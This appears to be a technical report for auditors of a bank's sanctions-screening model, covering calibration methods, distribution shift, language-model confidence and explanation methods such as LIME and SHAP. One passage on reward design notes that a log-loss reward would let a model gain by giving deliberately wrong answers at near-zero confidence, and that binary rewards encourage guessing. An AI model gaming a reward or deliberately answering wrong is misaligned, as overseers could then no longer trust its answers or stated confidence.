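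Histogram binning sorts the cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of right decisions in its bin:

q = right decisions in the bin / all decisions in the bin

Histogram binning needs more data than Platt scaling because every bin must have enough labelled cases. It gives all scores in a bin the same value, and it can reverse the order of two bins if the decisions in the higher one were right less often. This reversal is useful if it reflects a real difference in accuracy, but harmful if it arose by chance. On CIFAR-100, histogram binning raised LeNet's expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.9% to 6.5%.

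Isotonic regression chooses the bins itself. It looks for the map q that minimises

Σ (q(pᵢ) − yᵢ)², where q may never fall as p rises

Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower share of right decisions. The corrected scores form a staircase that never reverses the order of two scores but often makes them equal. The method needs plenty of data because it must estimate the height of every step. It is least reliable for the highest scores. If no two cases share a score, every score above the highest-scoring error in the sample becomes exactly 1, however few cases score that high.

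Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a single number T, the temperature:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for a yes/no decision, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0. It needs the least data of the four methods, but it cannot correct a model that is overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

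When a model chooses among several answers, the analyst divides all their raw scores by the temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities. The same answer still scores highest, so accuracy doesn't change, but the ranking of cases by confidence can change. Suppose one case has raw scores of 4, 3 and −10 for its three answers and another has 1.8, 0 and 0. The model's confidence is 0.73 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. At a temperature of 2, these fall to 0.62 and 0.55, so a bank that reviews its least confident decisions first would start with the second case instead of the first.

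### A worked example of temperature scaling

To find the temperature for the earlier 10,000 alerts, an analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the lowest log loss. Here, that temperature is 1.20. An alert with a stated confidence of 0.99 has a raw score of 4.6. Dividing by 1.20 gives 3.83, which the sigmoid converts to a confidence of 0.979. The table compares all the methods on the same alerts.

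| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression or histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 91% | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 60% | 0.669 | 0.648 | 0.60 |

Temperature scaling lowers the log loss from 0.304 to 0.299, but ECE stays at 0.033. It improves the scores of 0.99 and 0.70, which were too high, but worsens the score of 0.90, which was already slightly too low. It also moves the top 5,000 alerts below the auto-clear threshold of 0.98, so they would go to an analyst. Platt scaling would still clear them, although 3% of those decisions are wrong.

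Real networks are often easier to correct than this example because many are overconfident at all confidence levels. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which mixes the raw scores of all the answers. With 100 categories, this meant fitting 10,100 parameters using 5,000 images, and ECE rose to 25.5%.

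Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a simple method, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. A more flexible method, a version of isotonic regression that leaves the chosen answer unchanged, did better on all the networks they tested. An auditor can reasonably ask a supplier to compare at least one method of each kind.

### Why an audit needs fresh cases

The last column of the table matches the shares observed in the alerts exactly, because isotonic regression and histogram binning use those shares as their output. The expected calibration error (ECE) on the same alerts is therefore now zero, and it would be zero even if the shares were due to chance.

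Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, with all its scores close to 0.90, and an analyst recalibrates it using 20 bins of 50 alerts each. Chance moves the share of right decisions in a typical bin by about 3 percentage points, and the new scores copy these errors. The recalibration makes the model worse, but ECE measured on the same 1,000 alerts will be zero.

Researchers fit the correction on some of their labelled cases and measure the result on the rest. Minderer and colleagues used 20% of the ImageNet test pictures to fit the temperature and the other 80% to measure the result. An auditor should do the same and keep all of one customer's payments in the same group, because they tend to share errors. If the supplier used the audit cases to choose between recalibration methods, the auditor needs new cases.

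### Confidence-weighted accuracy and risky scores

Fresh cases don't help if the measure overlooks the dangerous errors. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose two measures to use together. Confidence-weighted accuracy is the share of all the stated confidence that went to right decisions:

cwA = Σ cᵢyᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is again the outcome, 1 or 0. If every decision has the same confidence, the measure equals ordinary accuracy. It rises when right decisions have higher confidence than wrong ones. The 10,000 alerts have an accuracy of 0.878 and a confidence-weighted accuracy of 0.895.

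The Calibrated Size Ratio tests for overconfidence. It sums 1/(1 − cᵢ) over the wrong decisions and divides by the number of all decisions. A wrong decision at 0.70 confidence adds 3.3 to the sum, and one at 0.99 adds 100. A calibrated model should have a ratio of about 1. The 10,000 alerts have a ratio of 2.04, which is more than 14 standard deviations too high.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If the supplier raised the 0.99 scores to 0.9999 without changing any decision, confidence-weighted accuracy would rise only from 0.8949 to 0.8953 and ECE from 0.033 to 0.038, while the Calibrated Size Ratio would rise from 2 to about 150.

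Martin-Maroto and colleagues tried both measures on fifteen real datasets using XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. They fitted the corrections on separate validation cases.

| Scores | Average confidence-weighted accuracy | Ratio more than 1 standard deviation too high | More than 3 standard deviations too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.876 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
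| Platt scaling | 0.879 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.884 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

Isotonic regression had the best confidence-weighted accuracy but by far the riskiest scores, because its top step often assigned a confidence of 1 and some of those decisions were wrong. The three datasets that count as risky after Platt scaling are weaker evidence of risky scores, because a calibrated model would exceed one standard deviation by chance about 16% of the time, or on about two datasets in fifteen, if the ratio follows a normal distribution. The study covers only one type of model and doesn't test temperature scaling.

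An analyst who prefers isotonic regression can avoid scores of exactly 1 by adding one imaginary right decision and one imaginary wrong decision to every step. A step with 50 right decisions out of 50 then gets a score of 51/52, or 0.981.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Recalibration assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when they don't. They trained networks on clean pictures and then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. They compared uncorrected networks, temperature scaling and ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a set with ten categories, ECE over the 80 distorted versions was as follows:

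| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in a quarter of the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling helped with mild distortions but much less with strong ones. Ensembles were less affected by strong distortions, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement.

The same study includes data that look more like a bank's, 37 million records that the advertising company Criteo released for predicting whether someone will click on an advert. The researchers replaced some category values with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling made calibration worse here, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the uncorrected network. The ensemble's ECE of 0.100 was also no better than the uncorrected network's,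 although its Brier score was better.

Networks can also assign high confidence to predictions about classes that were not in their training data. In one experiment, researchers trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

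Distortion usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a newer network that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated as its images get worse. Recalibration removes this initial underconfidence, which can leave the network worse calibrated on heavily distorted images. For a recent network called EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling left ECE 0.018 higher than no correction at the second-strongest level of distortion and 0.034 higher at the strongest. Temperature scaling also failed to help one model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where a temperature fitted to clear satellite images changed ECE on cloudy ones only from 0.400 to 0.403.

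Artificial distortions may not represent real changes in data well, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration data helped most, but methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar cases. Methods designed for distribution shift were not necessarily better than simple ones. Ensembles of networks whose training started from large general-purpose models were the best calibrated overall.

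A bank with no labels for its new cases has to make assumptions about what changed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that nobody can choose a suitable fixed temperature without labelled data from the new population. When only the mix of cases has changed, the bank can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this works only if each kind of case still has the same chance of each outcome and every kind in the new data also appears in the old data. A case with a spelling that never occurred in the old data fails the second condition.

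A change in the base rate is easier to correct if true and false matches each look the same as before. Suppose a model moves from a bank where 20% of alerts are true matches to one where 2% are. The overall odds that an alert is a false match were 4 to 1 and are now 49 to 1, which is 12.25 times higher. If the model gave an alert 0.90 confidence of being a false match, the odds for that alert rise from 9 to 1 to about 110 to 1, and the confidence should be 0.991. This correction adds the same amount to every raw score, which Platt scaling can do through b but temperature scaling cannot.

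### Sources of confidence in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is an ordinary class probability, which an analyst can recalibrate. Open answers are harder because the same decision can be worded in many ways, such as "clear the payment" and "let it through", and the probability is spread over all of them. Token probabilities are also not always available. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) asked five models to judge from a screenshot whether a software agent had finished its task. They used the confidence each model stated in writing because they couldn't get token probabilities from all five.

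Written confidence can be used with any model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a reasoning model normally writes its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence, so the number depends on everything before it. Earlier studies reviewed by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that written confidence is often too high and depends considerably on the prompt's wording. An auditor therefore needs to test the exact prompt the bank uses.

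An analyst can measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, without access to the model's internals or a confidence score written by the model. The analyst asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and if eight of the answers are "clear", the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and the scores are coarse, since a confidence of 0.99 needs at least 100 answers. The method also misses consistent mistakes, so a model that misreads a Turkish spelling the same way every time gets a confidence of 1.

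A probe can also use a network's internal values to predict whether an answer is right, although in tests by Dey and colleagues these values often added little to the full set of answer probabilities. Like recalibration, a probe relies on labelled answers that resemble the new cases.

### How training changes a model's confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, usually with log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. They then adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research showing that this second stage distorts the model's internal probabilities. People rate the answers they see, so their ratings don't directly reward probabilities that match how often the model is right.

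Developers often use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one in mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so the reward encourages models to guess when they are uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

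*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward that also depends on the stated confidence q:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is the outcome, again 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, and the reward is then p². With an 80% chance of being right, a model earns 0.64 by stating 0.8 and 0.60 by claiming certainty. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

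Replacing the squared penalty with log loss would undo this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could then give a deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence and incur almost no penalty. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the deliberate mistake. The same is true of any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

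*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward, based on the Brier score, but also draws on the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward for systems that are told only whether the option they chose was right. The system picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. It earns 1 minus the option's probability if the option is right and loses that probability if it is wrong. An option at 0.9 earns 0.1 or loses 0.9, which averages zero if it is right 90% of the time. On average, training with this reward moves the model in the direction that lowers its Brier score.

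These proofs concern incentives and assume that the model has learned the reward perfectly. Actual training may fall short of that, and the model may meet cases unlike its training questions. A supplier that uses such a reward should still provide calibration results on cases not used in training.

### Measurements on recent language models

A 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured written confidence in 2026. They ran every model three times, and one human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

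| Who answered | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The differences in ECE among the first four models are small enough to be due to chance. With 200 questions and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model with a Brier score of about 0.10 could have an average ECE of nearly 0.06. Flash-Lite's overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that a newer release can be much worse calibrated than an older one from the same company.

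Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models usually gave a confidence of 25%, the rate for a random guess among four options, but were right more often than that. At a bank, such underconfidence would cause some extra reviews but no wrong clearances.

Filling gaps in mathematical proofs was harder. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports similar ECEs for GPT-5.2 (0.12), Gemini 3.1 (0.12) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.13). But at the highest level of confidence, the difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only GPT-5.2 came close to what an auto-clear threshold requires.

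Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition the models received only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find them among many irrelevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. In the harder condition, the average confidence of those answers was 98.4, and 81.4% were right. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the average was 93.5, and 88.9% were right.

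Fable 5 did worse just below that range. Its answers with a confidence of 80 to 89 had an average confidence of 85.4, but only 65.4% were right. These figures are rough because there were only 26 such answers, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

### From benchmarks to deployed decisions

Treating a benchmark's answer key as correct can give misleading results, even in a laboratory. The automatic grader that Sánchez used could mark "$8.4M" wrong because the key said "$8.4 million". A matcher that accepted such variants changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right. In the main results, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, but the share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from the grader. Sanctions reviewers face harder judgments, because two records may not contain enough information to show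 whether they describe the same person.

The cases also differ. On ordinary photographs, Hekler and colleagues found the Vision Transformer better calibrated than ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring patches. When they repeated the comparison on four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers. In the screenshot study by Sumyk and Kosovan, GPT-4o was right in 91% of tasks on a Mac and 71% on Windows. A sanctioned person can also keep trying new spellings until one gets through, whereas the photographs were not designed to fool a classifier.

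Benchmark questions are usually hard enough that models get many of them wrong, but a bank needs to know about errors that happen at most once in a thousand clearances. Even if a model answered 200 questions without a mistake, the rule of three would support only the claim that its error rate is below 1.5%.

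## Explanations of individual scores and whether they help reviewers

An analyst who reviews a payment that the model did not clear often sees an explanation beside the score, such as a list of the features that raised or lowered it. Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. They can help an auditor find faults that a calibration test would miss. But they do not show how often the model is right, and people who read them do not reliably make better decisions.

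### Local surrogate models

LIME, one of the most popular methods, imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. To explain one payment's score, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the payment, each lacking some of its features, and runs the model on all of them. It then looks for a simple formula g that keeps this sum small:

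Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original payment. The formula is linear and uses only a few features, and its coefficients are the explanation. An analyst might see that the gap between the birth dates raised the score and the similar surnames lowered it.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor who cannot see the code can still use it. Its main weakness is that no linear formula will fit the model's score well if the score changes abruptly near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how closely the formula fits the model's scores on altered copies of the case.

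### Shapley attributions for a clearance score

SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between a case's score and the average score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases these shares on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

| Features included | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
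| Name similarity | 0.80 |
| Birth date | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The 0.80 is the average score of payments with this name similarity, whatever their birth dates. The effect of a feature depends on when it enters the calculation. Name similarity lowers the expected score by 0.10 if it comes first, but by only 0.03 if the birth date is already there. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

Name similarity: ½ × [(0.80 − 0.90) + (0.95 − 0.98)] = −0.065

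Birth date: ½ × [(0.98 − 0.90) + (0.95 − 0.80)] = +0.115

The two attributions add up to +0.05, the rise from the average of 0.90 to this payment's 0.95. With M features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the expected score given those features. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive method that meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

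Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also has to fill in the features that a combination leaves out, and many versions do this as if the features were independent. The model may then score implausible payments, such as one to a payee born after the transfer date. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP both evaluate the model on inputs that need not resemble real data.

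### Why an explanation cannot test a score

The Shapley formula uses the model's scores and no outcome labels, so analysts would see the same attributions, −0.065 and +0.115, whether the decisions scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time or 80%. Out of 1,000 such decisions, 50 would be wrong in the first case and 200 in the second.

If every score were 0.05 too high and the supplier lowered them all by that amount, the four values in the table would become 0.85, 0.75, 0.93 and 0.90. The attributions would still be −0.065 and +0.115, because they depend only on differences between scores. LIME's coefficients would also stay the same. An auditor therefore needs outcome labels, not just explanations, to test the scores.

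### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000, but would have received it if their income had been £45,000. A bank could tell a customer that their payment was held for review because their birth year was missing, and that the score would have been 0.99 with the year on file.

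Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations for people affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires describing how the model works internally. However, a decision usually has many counterfactuals. The ideal one changes as little as possible, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a £15,000 rise in income is a smaller change than a new job.

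A counterfactual explanation can accurately describe a bad model. Wachter and colleagues point out that it describes only what the decision-maker believes, which "need not reflect reality", and imagine someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. That person could truthfully say "I would not have trusted you if you had been born in August", even though a birth date is no reason to trust anyone.

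### Written rationales from language models

A language model can also write out reasons for its answer. Analysts find them easy to read, but they may not be the reasons that determined the decision, as some of the wrong clearances in Huyut's test suggest.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared language models' descriptions of how financial features affect predictions with the features' effects on the models' own predictions. They gave four small open models the facts of individual cases and asked for the probability that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay, or a financial worker's licence would lapse. They computed SHAP values from 250 cases per task to determine whether each feature tended to raise the probability, lower it or do neither. In separate prompts, they asked the models which of these three effects each feature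 would have.

The best model was Gemma-2-9B, whose answers matched its own SHAP values on 57% of features when it also had to write a short reason, and on 50% when it did not. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 29% and 25%. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In the bankruptcy task, Qwen's answer gave its most influential feature a positive effect, when the effect was strongly negative. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models reacted to words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names.

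These models were small and predicted poorly, some of them no better than chance on the licence task. The researchers also asked about features in general, so the results do not show how often a current model's stated reasons for a single decision are wrong. A bank can test this on its own system by changing one fact at a time. If removing the customer's nationality changes the decision from escalate to clear, and the original rationale did not mention nationality, the rationale omitted a fact that the decision depended on.

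### What explanations offer an auditor

Explanations are most useful for finding things to test. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. Removing many of these words raised its accuracy on the web pages to 69.0% but lowered it on the newsgroup posts.

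This is an example of a data leak, a clue in the training data that will be missing in real use. A calibration test on fresh posts from the same newsgroups could still have given a good result, because those posts have the same headers. An auditor could see this risk from the explanation but not from their own labels.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a clue the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. The fault was easy to recognise in a picture. The students also did not judge a good model for comparison, so some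 of the lost trust may have been general suspicion.

For a clearance model, an auditor would look for proxy variables, which stand in for something the model is not supposed to use. If the language of an address gets a large attribution, it may be a proxy for nationality. The auditor can then compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy for addresses in each language.

A feature with a small attribution can still be involved in a problem. The model in the earlier example made so many errors on Turkish spellings because it took too little account of them. The spelling's attribution would have been close to zero, so the explanations would not have revealed the problem. An auditor with outcome labels can avoid this limitation by explaining the errors instead of the scores, for example by computing SHAP values for the error-predicting models in Feng and colleagues' test.

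### How faithful the explanations are

All this assumes the explanation describes the model correctly. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can make an arbitrary decision look principled.

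To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, researchers usually keep only the features it ranks highest and check whether the prediction stays the same, or remove those features and measure how much the prediction changes. Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by training simple models that relied on at most ten words in any product review. They therefore knew exactly which words mattered, and LIME's explanations included over 90% of them.

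Results on more complicated models depend heavily on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. It measured faithfulness with a rank correlation, on which random attributions would score about zero. The average was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on California house prices, but 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME on wine quality. A bank therefore learns little from a supplier's evidence that SHAP works well on another dataset.

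An explanation can barely change from one run to the next and still be wrong. In a benchmark of three methods, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found LIME the most robust but low in faithfulness, at least with the settings it tested. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, was the least robust. Ordinary data preparation can also affect explanations. Research reviewed in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that grouping ages into bands can shift the importance that SHAP assigns to features.

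### When methods disagree

An auditor who applies two explanation methods to the same decision will often get different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements between them. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

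Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Other measures showed less disagreement, but they can overstate agreement. One is the share of features that two top-five lists have in common, and any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

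Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In a model that multiplies name similarity by a fixed weight, a gradient-based method measures how steeply the score changes with name similarity, while SHAP measures how far this payment's name similarity has moved the score from the average. If the payee's name similarity happens to be average, SHAP gives it zero, however large the weight. An analyst who sees only the two lists cannot tell that both are correct.

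Practitioners have no agreed way to resolve conflicts between explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, so an auditor should compute them independently instead of accepting the supplier's.

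### Uncertainty ranges and simpler models

Explanations that rely on random samples vary from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty this creates in LIME. SHAP estimates have the same problem. AlMarri and colleagues used only four orderings of the features per case, because even that took about 440 calls to the language model per explanation. If a supplier estimated the attribution of name similarity in the two-feature example from four orders drawn independently at random, there would be a one in eight chance that all four were the same, which would give an estimate of −0.10 or −0.03 instead of −0.065.

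BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, the Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, give a range for each feature's attribution. If the range includes zero, an analyst can't reliably tell whether the feature raised or lowered the score. A narrow range means only that the method has computed the attribution precisely, and doesn't show how often decisions with a confidence score of 0.95 are right.

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", so reviewers need no approximation and face no conflicting explanations. The usual reply is that complex models are often more accurate. Simple models are not always readable either, and Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone can follow a linear formula with hundreds of features. Krishna and colleagues cite an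 experiment in which people became worse at noticing a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly interpretable.

For a clearance model with a dozen features, a tree may be only slightly less accurate than a neural network, and a bank can measure the difference by comparing their Brier scores on the same labelled alerts. A tree also makes calibration easier to check. Each of its end points is a written rule with one score, such as 0.99 when birth years differ by more than five and nationalities differ, so the auditor can count the errors under each rule.

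Even when a score comes with an explanation, the auditor still has to count how often such scores are right. *Investigating Calibrated Classification Scores through the Lens of Interpretability* (Torabian, 2023) treats calibration and interpretability as separate properties. A decision tree's score can be easy to explain and still be too high. If 20 training alerts reached an end point and all were false matches, the tree would give later alerts at that end point a confidence of 1 that they are false matches. With only 20 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

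### Reviewers who see a confidence score

People respond to displayed confidence, which helps when high confidence goes with right answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. When right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points.

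The helpful labels that Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated" are closer to a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones. One in ten answers with a calibrated score of 0.9 would still be wrong, and participants in this study accepted high-confidence errors most often. The study's measure of automation bias, the tendency to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, was 0.46 when the wrong advice had high confidence, 0.07 when it had medium confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence. Participants also rejected right advice much more often when its confidence was low. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have affected the figures.

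Displayed confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence. For some, self-confidence then matched accuracy less closely, and they made more errors. An analyst who sees 0.97 beside every alert may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

People can learn to correct a miscalibrated score with enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to use an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 trials. They described each person's judgments with a calibration intercept, representing general trust in the AI, and a slope, representing sensitivity to its score. At the start, people typically treated a confidence of 50% as if it were about 65%. By the end, they had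 largely adjusted to the AI they were working with.

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed condition, 44% of participants never learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. If a score's errors increase near the top, reviewers are therefore unlikely to discover this for themselves.

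Learning was much easier in the experiment than it is in a bank. The AI was wrong half the time, its scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, and feedback was immediate. An analyst whose model makes one wrong clearance in 1,000 might work for weeks without seeing an error, and might never find out about the ones that occurred. A bank should therefore correct the scores instead of expecting its analysts to compensate.

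### Reviewers who see an explanation

Explaining an individual answer has often done little to improve people's accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After also reading an explanation, they were right 48.8% of the time but were more confident. Accepting every AI answer would have made them right about 76% of the time.

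The style of the explanation may not matter much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. Participants' average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 respectively on a 1-to-7 scale, and the groups did not differ in how much they said they relied on the AI. People were slightly less confident when the AI was uncertain, whichever explanation they got.

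*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A supplier who asks users whether they find the explanations convincing may be measuring this increase in confidence.

Other results are more favourable to explanations. In a study of people answering questions together with AI, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, while the quality of the explanation made a substantial difference. It also cites earlier work in which explanations helped when they revealed where the AI might fail. For an analyst reviewing a sanctions alert, "the list gives no birth date for this man" would probably be more useful than a fluent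 summary of why the names look different.

The students in the husky experiment looked at ten explanations together and judged whether the model was sound, whereas most of these participants judged one answer at a time. A fault that recurs across cases is easier to see than an error in one answer. This suggests that explanations are better suited to auditors who examine many decisions than to analysts who must decide about one payment. Most of the participants were also members of the public working on puzzles or quiz questions, and trained analysts might use the same explanations more effectively.

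### Why calibration may not be enough for a human decision

In some experiments, people made better decisions with exaggerated confidence scores than with calibrated ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) offer an explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. When a decision depends on the score alone, as in automatic clearance, a threshold on a calibrated score is the best rule. But a human reviewer also has their own view, often based on information the model lacks, and combining that view with the score can lead to poor decisions.

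The construction in their proof works for a clearance system. Suppose an analyst forms an opinion of each of 600 alerts before seeing the model's confidence that the alert is a false match. Each filled cell in the table shows the percentage of false matches among 100 alerts, and the empty cells contain no alerts.

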